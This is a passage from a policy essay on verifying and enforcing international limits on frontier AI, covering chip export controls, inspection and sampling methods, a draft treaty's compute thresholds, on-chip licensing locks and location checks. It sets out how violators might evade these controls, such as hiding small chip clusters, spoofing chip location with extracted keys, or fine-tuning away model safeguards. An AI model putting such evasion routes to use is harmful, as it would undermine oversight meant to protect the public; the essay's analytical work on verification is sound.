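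The pact does little so far. Its signatories agreed on what they want to protect, from chips and software to ports and power networks, and proposed five working groups. 观察者网 points out that they have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, has had a common list since the 1970s. The ten signatories also do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, which are two of the chokepoints the policy depends on.

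Funding is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of a planned $250 million fund Congress had approved or the State Department had spent. It also could not confirm that anyone had won the contract for a $50 million system to verify sensitive cargo. The system would start in Panama and might eventually make smuggling harder.

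Singapore's case shows that membership brings little trust. It signed the declaration on the same day that BIS released the rule requiring licences to export advanced chips there.

### Training, mass use and a single copy

The number of chips a task needs largely determines whether these controls can prevent it. The figures below are in H100s and use the same rough arithmetic as the earlier estimates.

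| Task | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Run one copy of Kimi K2.6 | 8 |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 24 |
| Run 10,000 agents at once, at a guess | 1,600 |
| Train the trillion-parameter example in 40 days | 2,000 |
| Repeat the computation of Grok 4's training in 100 days | about 145,000 |

The middle estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 would almost cover the last row. But smuggled chips end up with many buyers, and gathering 140,000 of them in one building, with enough networking and power to run them, would be very hard to hide. The controls make frontier training slower and more expensive for China, and push its developers towards foreign data centres, where Washington has some influence over the owners.

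Whether export controls can hold back mass use of AI is less certain. China's shortage of chips limits how many people and agents its companies can serve, and nobody can smuggle enough hardware to run a whole economy. But the work of serving them can easily be split among scattered sites and slower chips, and Huawei only has to make more chips to ease the shortage.

Chip export controls can't prevent what the first two rows describe. Even at the lowest smuggling estimate, 10,000 chips in a year would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, each able to run Kimi K2.6 if the chips had as much memory as an H100. Somebody in a country without restrictions can buy or rent such a server, and a rented one would be far below the new rule's threshold.

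Smaller models need even less. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card is too fast to be sold in China without a license, so in early 2025 the company released a slower Chinese version that scored just under the 4,800 limit. It had the same 32 GB of memory as the original, so it could hold the same downloaded models.

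## What would monitoring and verification add?

Export controls track chips until delivery but reveal little about what the buyer does with them. They also hardly affect the countries that already have most of the chips, which are the countries an AI club would most need to know about. The strongest open-weight models come from China, a likely founding member, and many of the weights most worth stealing are on American servers. Learning whether a member is about to publish a dangerous model, or is guarding its weights carelessly, requires looking inside its companies and data centres.

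Emery-Xu and colleagues designed NPT+ to spare the great powers this kind of scrutiny. Their verifiable limits would impose it on everyone, along with caps on development. In one version, states enforce caps on their own developers, and a third party may check on them but cannot stop anything. In the other, an international body gets some control over development itself, for example by making large training runs impossible without its permission. Both versions address the danger of a member losing control of a system while building it, which a club only reduces.

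Self-reporting by developers would not be enough. The EU, the United States and China all have some form of it, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that it does not replace outside oversight.

### Making a model and using one

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes outside checks as part of a complete draft treaty. The treaty would stop everyone, including the United States and China, from building AI far beyond human ability until somebody knows how to do it safely. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers such AI a threat to human survival. A government that doesn't share this fear could still use most of the proposal's methods to support a club.

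They argue that checking whether somebody is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether somebody is using an existing one for something dangerous. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. With the methods of 2025, it also depends on fast connections between those chips, so inspectors could install slow network cables that permit inference but prevent large-scale training. (Some newer training methods make the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training writing answers.) Inspectors can't detect dangerous use from chip activity, because a poisoner's question puts the same load on a chip as a chemist's.

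Detecting the training run is more important when the trained model is cheap to run. Inspectors have one large site to find before the weights get out, but afterwards any eight-chip server in the world might be running a copy.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that monitoring use could mostly wait, because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence just by being run. That assumption is much harder to believe after the Navier–Stokes result. They also warn in the draft that checks on use will become more difficult and expensive as models improve, and might become impossible.

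### What each method can catch

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers fit most naturally under oversight, tamper-evident records and cryptography under proof, and chip registers and declared data centres under infrastructure.

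Some mechanisms are much closer to ready than others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the readiness of each. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists. The table combines these grades with the cluster sizes at which Scher and colleagues expect each method to work. The smallest activities given for workload checks and auditors are rough judgements.

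| Method | What it detects | Smallest activity it could catch | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and chain of custody | Chips that go missing after leaving the factory | 16 H100s, with gaps below 1,000 | High |
| Declared data centres | Large groups of chips outside registered sites | Just over 16 H100s | Medium |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips at a known or suspected site | About 100 H100s, less reliably 16 | High |
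| Satellite and power evidence | Large secret sites | About 10,000 H100s, sometimes 1,000 | High, as a form of espionage |
| Workload checks | Forbidden work at a declared site | Work that fills a fair share of the chips' time | High from outside the chips, low inside them |
| Auditors inside firms | Forbidden training or research at a known firm | A single project | Medium |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | 16 H100s or fewer, if somebody talks | High |

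These grades cover only technology, not politics. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no member has ever done so.

A chip register would start at the factory. Few companies make AI chips, and the chips are easy to recognise by how much high-bandwidth memory they have, so inspectors could record nearly every new one and follow it through packaging and sale to a data centre. Chips already sold would be much harder to track. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. Some existing chips could report their location after a software update, but an owner who wanted to hide them would not install it.

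Satellites and electricity data help to find undeclared sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts, excluding cooling. A site that size usually has its own substation and gives off heat that a satellite can detect. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants also use a lot of power, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that it hasn't been turned into a data centre. A thousand chips need only 0.7 megawatts, which is normal for a large commercial building.

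Neither method shows what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to find out without letting inspectors read everything. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic between machines. The operator commits to a record of the work, for instance by handing over a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the record later. Inspectors then pick records at random and check them on computers with no outside connection. If the recorded work doesn't match the traffic, or doesn't produce the recorded result, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

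Checking records at random works better when more of them are forbidden. If a share *f* of the records is forbidden and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When a secret training run makes up 1% of the records, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding it. If one record in ten million belongs to a conversation about making a pathogen, inspectors need about 30 million checks for the same chance, and they also have to understand what they are reading. Sampling is therefore a good way to police training but not rare misuse.

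Cryptography could in principle remove the need for inspectors to see the records. Lawfare explains that one country can run an agreed program on its private data and show another only the result, with proof that it used the right program and data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case for proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims that such tools might check, such as that a data centre is running only a model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following agreed code. Amodo is building such tools, so it has a stake in the idea. In the network-tap design, the strongest proofs are a fallback, to be used "if and when they mature".

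People can notice things that equipment misses. Since 1978, the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, and Scher suggests placing auditors inside AI firms in the same way. The auditors could read research plans and training code, perhaps with an AI system that reports only possible violations so that the firm's other secrets stay protected. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find projects that no auditor knows about. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Frontier AI research probably depends on no more than tens of thousands of people, so it would be hard to staff a large secret project without hiring somebody who might talk, though this will become easier once AI systems do most of the research.

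### A treaty with numbers in it

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines nearly all of these methods. It sets limits on the total number of operations in a training run:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without telling anybody.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer has to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
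- Above 10^24, training is forbidden, apart from exceptions for things like self-driving cars.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10^23.

The trillion-parameter example from earlier, at 2.9 × 10^24 operations, would be almost three times the limit. Grok 4's estimated training compute would be 500 times the limit.

To enforce these limits, the treaty regulates groups of chips. Any group with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility. States have 120 days to move such groups there and to register the type, number and location of the chips. They must give 14 days' notice before moving a chip, and a broken chip counts as working until somebody certifies its destruction. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, its operator has to switch the chips off.

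The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their theoretical speed, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic, would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An owner could therefore pass the first limit quickly without declaring anything, but would need years to pass the second.

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic by the drafters' own estimates. In an appendix, they expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, 1,000 on the tenth, 100 on the hundredth, and 16 only in the second year. These dates closely match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 operations, so the schedule seems to describe how fast the authorities would have to be rather than how fast they could be. Elsewhere the drafters say that groups of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find,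 that it is unclear whether groups of 1,000 are, and that finding groups of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult.

The rules for surprise inspections have a larger weakness. A council made up at first of the United States and China has to approve each inspection by consensus. On a plain reading, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country also has a say in who the inspectors are. Scher and colleagues took the idea of surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which doesn't let countries refuse them. They rely on both countries' intelligence services to make up for this weakness, but intelligence reports are harder to show to the rest of the world than inspectors' reports.

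The thresholds would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. They set their ban a little below the 3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. At a threefold rate, 10^24 operations should be enough to train a better model than V3 by December 2026. To keep people from training more capable models, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in about a year and a half at the sixfold rate that Epoch AI estimates.

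For this reason the treaty also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. The drafters say they are not excited about this but see no other way to keep ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous. This restriction is the most intrusive part of the treaty and probably the hardest to check. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

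### Three things a violator might do

A state that wanted to repeat Grok 4's training run would need about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, and the chips alone would draw about 100 megawatts. Every method in the table has a chance of detecting a run this large. Satellites should find a secret site, and inspectors would already be present at a declared data centre. A run just above the treaty's limit would be harder to catch, because 1,000 chips could finish it in 12 days, and satellites are only somewhat useful at that size. The treaty therefore works best against frontier runs, which are also the ones a club would care about most if it mainly wanted to stay ahead.

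Suppose a group hides 100 H100s in a warehouse. The chips use about as much electricity as 100 American homes, too little for a satellite to reveal them. Sales records, black-market investigations and informants might lead the authorities to the group. It would need about four months to reach 10^24 operations, and could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. But it could run several hundred agents, if the earlier guess of 50 agents for every eight chips is right, or look for better training methods. Scher points out that ideas that work on a small scale often fail on a large one, so the group would eventually have to test its discoveries on a bigger, more visible cluster or pass them to somebody who has one.

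In the third case, somebody downloads Kimi K2.6 and runs it on one server with eight H100s, which has half the computing power the treaty allows without a declaration. The limits on training don't apply because nobody is training a model. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". The treaty doesn't try to stop such use, and its drafters concede that people will keep using models whose weights are already public.

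They think governments could prevent large modifications to those models. But removing a model's safeguards, the modification that matters most for misuse, can take only a few dozen training examples. Training Kimi K2.6 on a million more tokens, far more than those examples contain, needs about 2 × 10^17 operations, which is 50,000 times below the reporting threshold.

For now, larger models are harder to run within the treaty's limit of 16 H100s. Kimi K3 takes up 1,560 GB, while 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so a machine that holds all of K3 in its chips' memory exceeds the limit and would have to be in a declared facility. The treaty seems to restrict these models by accident, since its drafters chose 16 chips with training in mind. The restriction also won't last if smaller models catch up with K3 as quickly as they caught up with GPT-4.

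### The five tests

Emery-Xu and colleagues say any plan of this kind must analyse five things: how soon others would discover a violation, how long the violator would need to get from the first forbidden step to a usable capability (the breakout time), whether other states could disrupt the project in that time, what position the major powers would be in if the regime collapsed, and how to get from the present to such a regime. Below are rough results for the first three, applied to the draft treaty.

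| Case | Time to discovery | Breakout time | Could others stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-sized run on 100,000 H100s | Days | Two to five months | Yes, if they act quickly |
| 100 hidden H100s | Months, or never | About four months to reach 10^24 operations | Only with a good tip |
| Kimi K2.6 on one server | Probably never | None, as the model is finished | No |

The treaty works well for discovering violations where its rules are simple. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect inspectors to be slower when they have to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing power than when a whole class of activity is forbidden. A cap on operations is a simple rule, but the list of approved techniques and the boundary between permitted and forbidden research are more complicated, and disputes about them could delay a finding for months.

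Breakout time depends on how large a training run the violator wants. A state that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations in under three hours, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take two to five months, depending on how efficiently it used the chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty leaves breakout times short because it lets states keep their chips. If states scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more, but they decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth losing the chips' other uses.

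If sanctions and other pressure failed, the treaty would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. Requiring chips to be in known places makes such attacks easier, as the drafters intend. It also gives each power's rivals a regularly updated list of targets, which matters for the fourth test. If the treaty collapsed, every state would still have its chips, so the United States would keep its large advantage in hardware. But it would have given up its lead in models, as the drafters acknowledge, and China would have shown the United States where its computing power is. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that caps, by keeping competitors close together, might increase the number of states one step from a breakthrough when the rules fail.

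The draft suggests proceeding in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint statements and limited declarations of their chips, then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs, and only after that negotiate binding limits. They made a start in September 2026, when they agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). In November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described both the formal dialogue and the emergency channel as moving forward. An emergency channel does not require either side to let anyone into a data centre, so it still falls far short of inspections. Whether the two countries would ever allow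 inspections is as much a political question as a technical one.

### Auditors or new equipment?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by what they require of the inspected country. Some, such as satellites, need little or no cooperation. Others need access, and a third group needs special rules for the hardware. People who work on verification disagree about how much the methods that need access can achieve without those that need hardware rules.

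*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is optimistic that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for the many ideal technical tools that don't exist yet. An auditor who can walk through the building, read the training code and question the engineers doesn't need a chip that records its own activity. Scher and colleagues would also start this way, with inspectors permanently on site.

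Giving an auditor access to a data centre risks exposing other secrets, which may include a company's most valuable weights, its customers' private data and perhaps a government's military work. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies in the same country find it difficult to agree on tests of public models, inspectors from a rival state will find it much harder to gain access to secret ones.

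*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) makes the main argument for new equipment. It concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development on thousands of specialised chips would pose no worse problems than those arms control has already managed. That preparation includes developing a secure and affordable device that inspectors would use to check hardware without exposing what is on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to a difficulty that may not have a technical solution. A rival has to understand such a device to trust it, but the same knowledge makes the device easier to sabotage.

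The equipment will also take time to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chips with good built-in monitoring, and thought in 2025 that this work had barely begun. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from the same year, gives a more optimistic assessment for data centres. It finds that some agreements could be verified with existing hardware, and that with serious effort states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years.

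The optimists seem right that large training runs at declared sites can be verified. A few dozen auditors with full access could tell whether a known data centre was training a frontier model, and they could start as soon as they were admitted. But they could not keep up with how the model was used. If 10,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 43 billion tokens a day, so outsiders would need automatic records and sampling to get any idea of what the agents were working on.

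Neither the auditors nor the new equipment can reach a downloaded model on an undeclared server, because the auditors don't know where the server is and the equipment is in someone else's data centre. The manufacturer could restrict that server only if it had built a restriction into the chips before selling them, and the chips in use today have none that would withstand a determined owner.

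## What would control of the physical infrastructure add?

An inspector who discovers a forbidden training run can report it but must rely on others to act. Whoever controls the hardware can act directly, by refusing to sell a country chips or by building chips that stop working when somebody moves them or breaks the rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues name such tight control as the alternative to extensive monitoring if a club can't contain AI by denial alone. Proposals range from a condition on future chip sales to a world body that controls the whole supply.

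### Chips in exchange for inspections

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) proposes two institutions that depend on each other. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier training, check that members follow them, and help members share the benefits, for example by building their skills and computing facilities. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement is modeled on Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards.

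Members get chips for training models and running them on a large scale, along with some assurance that other members aren't undercutting their safety rules. A country that stays out or breaks the rules can't buy new chips until it complies. The agency needs the agreement because it would otherwise have little to threaten a cheating country with, and exporters need the agency so that they have a common way to decide who deserves chips.

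The United States already withholds chips, so the agreement would add a way for countries to earn them. Belfield uses this to answer the charge that the agreement would antagonise China, since existing controls offered China no such path. But Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. An agency limited to allies would exclude the country that publishes the strongest open-weight models and is building its own chip industry.

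Belfield argues that the threat would work because nobody can usefully stockpile chips. They become outdated within years or even months, and a company that can't buy new ones drops out of the competition. This is true at the frontier, but a server that can run Kimi K2.6 today will still run it in 2030, and will probably run something better by then, because models of a given size keep improving. Losing access to new chips would therefore have little effect on someone who only wanted a fixed capability.

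### Following each chip to its owner

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, instead aims to keep chips away from terrorist groups and small pariah states, and relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers. Under its plan for "compute security", a seller needs a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Buyers with a good record are exempt if they report every resale or move. Officers visit data centres to check the chips against the records, and tamper-evident cameras show whether the chips are still there between visits. When an owner declares a chip broken or obsolete, someone verifies that it is out of use so that nobody can secretly resell it.

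They think China might agree to guard its own chips in the same way. Their precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped Russia secure nuclear and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have a large AI cluster, so guarding chips seems easier for them to agree on than limits on themselves.

Keeping track of the chips would be hard. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Belfield's remark in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling "relatively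 small and insignificant" now looks much too optimistic.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also overstates how easily satellites can find undeclared data centres, since they would miss a few servers in a warehouse. Its plan would make it harder for terrorists to assemble a large cluster, but most wouldn't need one.

### Chips that report where they are

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also have the chips themselves help with enforcement. The best-developed method checks a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since nothing travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than

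distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal's round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Frankfurt. Ansari cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

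*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It concludes that such a system is feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The researchers compared the system with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. According to Tavenner, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the system did, although the researchers would still use them to follow up on leads.

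Smugglers who extracted a chip's secret key could move the chip thousands of kilometres away and leave a small device in the approved data centre to answer in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear whether current chips could resist such an attack.

The US Congress is considering whether to require location checks through the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that may become part of the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives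 never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The industry has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty and Foster has a reason to understate it, but CSET's findings are closer to his account.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On a plain reading, a chip that stays with its present owner abroad would not need one. The department could also choose periodic audits instead of signals from the chip, and Rehman points out that owners can prepare for an audit if they know when it is coming.

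### Chips that stop working

A location check only monitors a chip, but it becomes a form of control if the chip shuts down when it fails the check. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes two controls that developers could build into chips. With "offline licensing", a chip needs a valid licence to operate. With a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at full speed only with certain other chips, which prevents owners from combining many chips into a large cluster.

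Ansari describes a version of offline licensing from the research institute RAND that cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. In Petrie's design, thousands of small security blocks across the chip each count down an allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, the blocks introduce errors that make the chip useless. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari doubts that the blocks could stay that small once engineers protected them against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

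No working prototype of these controls exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the companies started in January 2027, the new chips would become common between mid-2032 and early 2035. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests a defence contract with Nvidia, which the American government could force the company to prioritise.

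*Superintelligence Strategy* expects a quicker solution, because manufacturers could add licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that runs them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* agrees that this may be possible but considers it very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to bypass it. It suggests adding security cameras, which would require access to the building where the chips are kept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip controls as severe and unsolved. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that their measures would be imperfect and hope mainly to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

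Ansari argues that this could be enough. A state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips, and inspectors might later find the damage. This is a good argument for frontier training, but someone who wants to run Kimi K2.6 has to break into only eight chips.

Limits on networking have the same weakness. A rule that lets eight chips work together at full speed, as many ordinary customers need, also lets them run that model. Ansari adds that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, so slow links may not prevent training for much longer either.

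### Models that run only on chosen machines

A developer can also restrict the model rather than the chip. Clifford and Saravanan (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tested ways to make a stolen model harder to use on unauthorised hardware. One was to make the model work poorly if its weights are rounded to fewer bits. If this worked on a trillion-parameter model, a thief couldn't usefully shrink the file from 2 TB to 500 GB, and would need four servers of H100s instead of one. The researchers also tied models to features of particular hardware, such as the number of clock cycles that arithmetic takes. These locks barely reduce performance, but Clifford and Saravanan aim only to deter unauthorised use, and a thief could still get around a lock by making major adjustments to the model.

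*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes stronger methods. A developer can encrypt the weights so that only a secure area inside an approved chip can decrypt them, and the H100 already has such an area. However, Ansari reports that these areas do not yet cover work spread over several chips, which a trillion-parameter model requires. A developer can also use tiny physical differences between chips to make a model calculate correctly only on its intended chip. The company Taalas goes further and builds the weights permanently into the circuits of a chip that can run nothing else. Its chips produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a general-purpose AI chip.

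A model built into a chip is a physical object, so its maker can count and withhold copies, which nobody can do with a file. A club might offer such chips as compensation. A country that owned one would keep its AI even if a foreign government ordered a company to close its API. Copying the model would require reading the weights out of the silicon. But the club could never correct or withdraw the model.

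Binding a model to hardware protects it only as long as nobody has leaked or published a usable copy of the weights.

### The plan of 1946

The strongest form of control is older than the NPT. In early 1946, Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, headed a committee on the international control of atomic energy, with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal. Their report, which Emery-Xu and colleagues quote, concluded unanimously that there was "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection and police-like methods. The reasons were "not merely technical". As long as countries ran their own plants, national rivalry would tempt them to misuse the plants, and inspectors would face endless disputes about what each one was for.

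The Acheson–Lilienthal Report therefore proposed that an international authority should own or control the dangerous stages, from the uranium and thorium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. Countries could still carry out safer work themselves. If anyone other than the authority ran a dangerous plant, that alone would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what the owner intended.

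Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with an added rule that no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed first, and it refused to surrender its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

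In the version that Emery-Xu and colleagues propose for AI, an international body would control the supply chain for advanced chips and monitor where the chips go. It might also keep some training methods secret. Countries and companies could still do much of the work, including writing code and analysing data, as long as nobody could create the most advanced AI without the body's involvement. Inspectors would no longer have to examine each country's training runs and decide which were acceptable. The body would still have to look for secret chip factories, but these are easier to find than data centres. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants were making reasonably advanced chips in 2023.

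They also think a monopoly might develop without anyone taking over the chip supply. For instance, if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, their lead might become so large that nobody would try to catch up. This looks doubtful in late 2026, because free models are only months behind the best commercial ones.

### Old chips, small machines and new factories

All these proposals have trouble with hardware that already exists or that somebody else could make.

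| Proposal | Chips already sold | Ordinary devices | New chip makers | Falling hardware needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Keep working | Mostly exempt | Could supply excluded countries | Old chips can do more each year |
| Compute security | Covered if officials can find them | Outside the plan | Covered if their governments join | Smaller, less visible purchases become dangerous |
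| On-chip controls | Weak firmware controls at best | Not covered | Could sell chips without locks | A few unlocked chips can do more |
| Hardware-bound models | Cannot easily run the bound model | Can still run open models | Would need to copy the lock or remove it | Outsiders can train their own equivalent |
| International monopoly | The body must collect or monitor them | Outside its control | The body must take them over | It must control ever smaller groups of chips |

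Chips already sold are a temporary problem if the main concern is frontier AI. If every new chip had a reliable lock from a certain day, and the world's raw computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, unlocked chips would provide about 38% of the total after one year and 2% after four. But they would remain usable until they broke or somebody collected them, and a tiny share of them would be enough to run one copy of a model.

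Falling hardware needs make the slow arrival of locked chips a much more serious problem. On the faster estimate, developing and spreading the locks would take five and a half years. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall about 420-fold in that time. A developer could then train a model as capable as the trillion-parameter example in 40 days with five H100s instead of 2,000, provided the new model was small enough to fit in their memory. The trend may well slow before 2032, but it would have to slow a great deal for the controls to still cover this sort of training.

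New chip makers could undermine the controls from outside. Ansari thinks chip-making may become less concentrated before the most useful on-chip controls are ready. Very strict controls could even hasten that change, since a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues suggests that they can speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry. Once Huawei has chips to spare, a country refused chips under the Secure Chips Agreement could buy from Huawei instead. A monopoly would have to include China's chip factories too, which it could hardly do without Beijing's consent.

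These proposals deliberately exclude most ordinary devices. Belfield would regulate only the most advanced AI chips, about one in every 400,000 chips, and leave small-scale computing alone. Ansari cites Puri's warning that thresholds low enough to stop small dangerous models would also disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a monopoly might not be enough. If "even modest AI" allows rogue actors to develop powerful bioweapons, which they think is likely, the monopoly can't protect people just by staying ahead, and "some form of global verification would be necessary". This removes much of the monopoly's appeal, because its main advantage was that it would need less intrusive monitoring. The verification would also have to reach small machines, where inspectors are least likely to find anything.

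*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes both controls on chips and an international agreement not to publish the weights of models that match expert virologists. The agreement could work without any control of hardware, but only for models that nobody has published yet.

### Who holds the switch?

Many countries would object to running their economies on chips that a foreign government could turn off. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones, and notes that the IAEA has no power to shut down a member's reactors remotely. Governments could also misuse a chip register against their own citizens, and large AI companies could shape the licensing rules to keep out competitors.

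The usual reply is to divide the power. Petrie and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, would require approval from all or most of a group of governments. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that each major power could hold a cryptographic key, so that a training run could start only if they all consented. They think the United States and China might be more willing to give each other keys to a third party's computers than to their own. Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative. Requiring everyone's consent would also let any key holder block work that all the others wanted.

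As a cruder safeguard, Emery-Xu and colleagues also propose putting the monopoly's data centres where any major power could destroy them. They argue that the monopoly might lack the physical means to dominate the world, much as an international scientific agency with nuclear material would have no missiles to deliver a warhead. This comparison is weak because a body with the world's best models might do great damage through computer networks alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a group of states could capture the body and shut others out, and that countries of the Global South would hesitate to trust it.

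The economic cost is harder to estimate. Belfield answers that the controls would cover less than 1% of even the high-end chips. But AI companies depend on these chips, so their small number is a poor guide to their value. A monopoly would also weaken the competition that has helped make AI cheaper.

Licensing chips creates risks even for users who obey the rules. If chips need a new licence every day, a cyberattack on the licensing servers or a dispute between governments could shut down computers in hospitals and banks by the next morning. Year-long licences would protect legitimate users better, but smuggled chips could keep working for up to a year after they were stolen.

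## Would the major powers accept such a regime?

Nobody can force the United States or China to open its data centres or put locks on its chips, so a regime that depends on either measure needs their consent. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the two countries would give it. In a list of arms control treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century, they find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits, in the NPT for example, but they could rely on a great power to protect them, whereas a great power has no stronger state to protect it.

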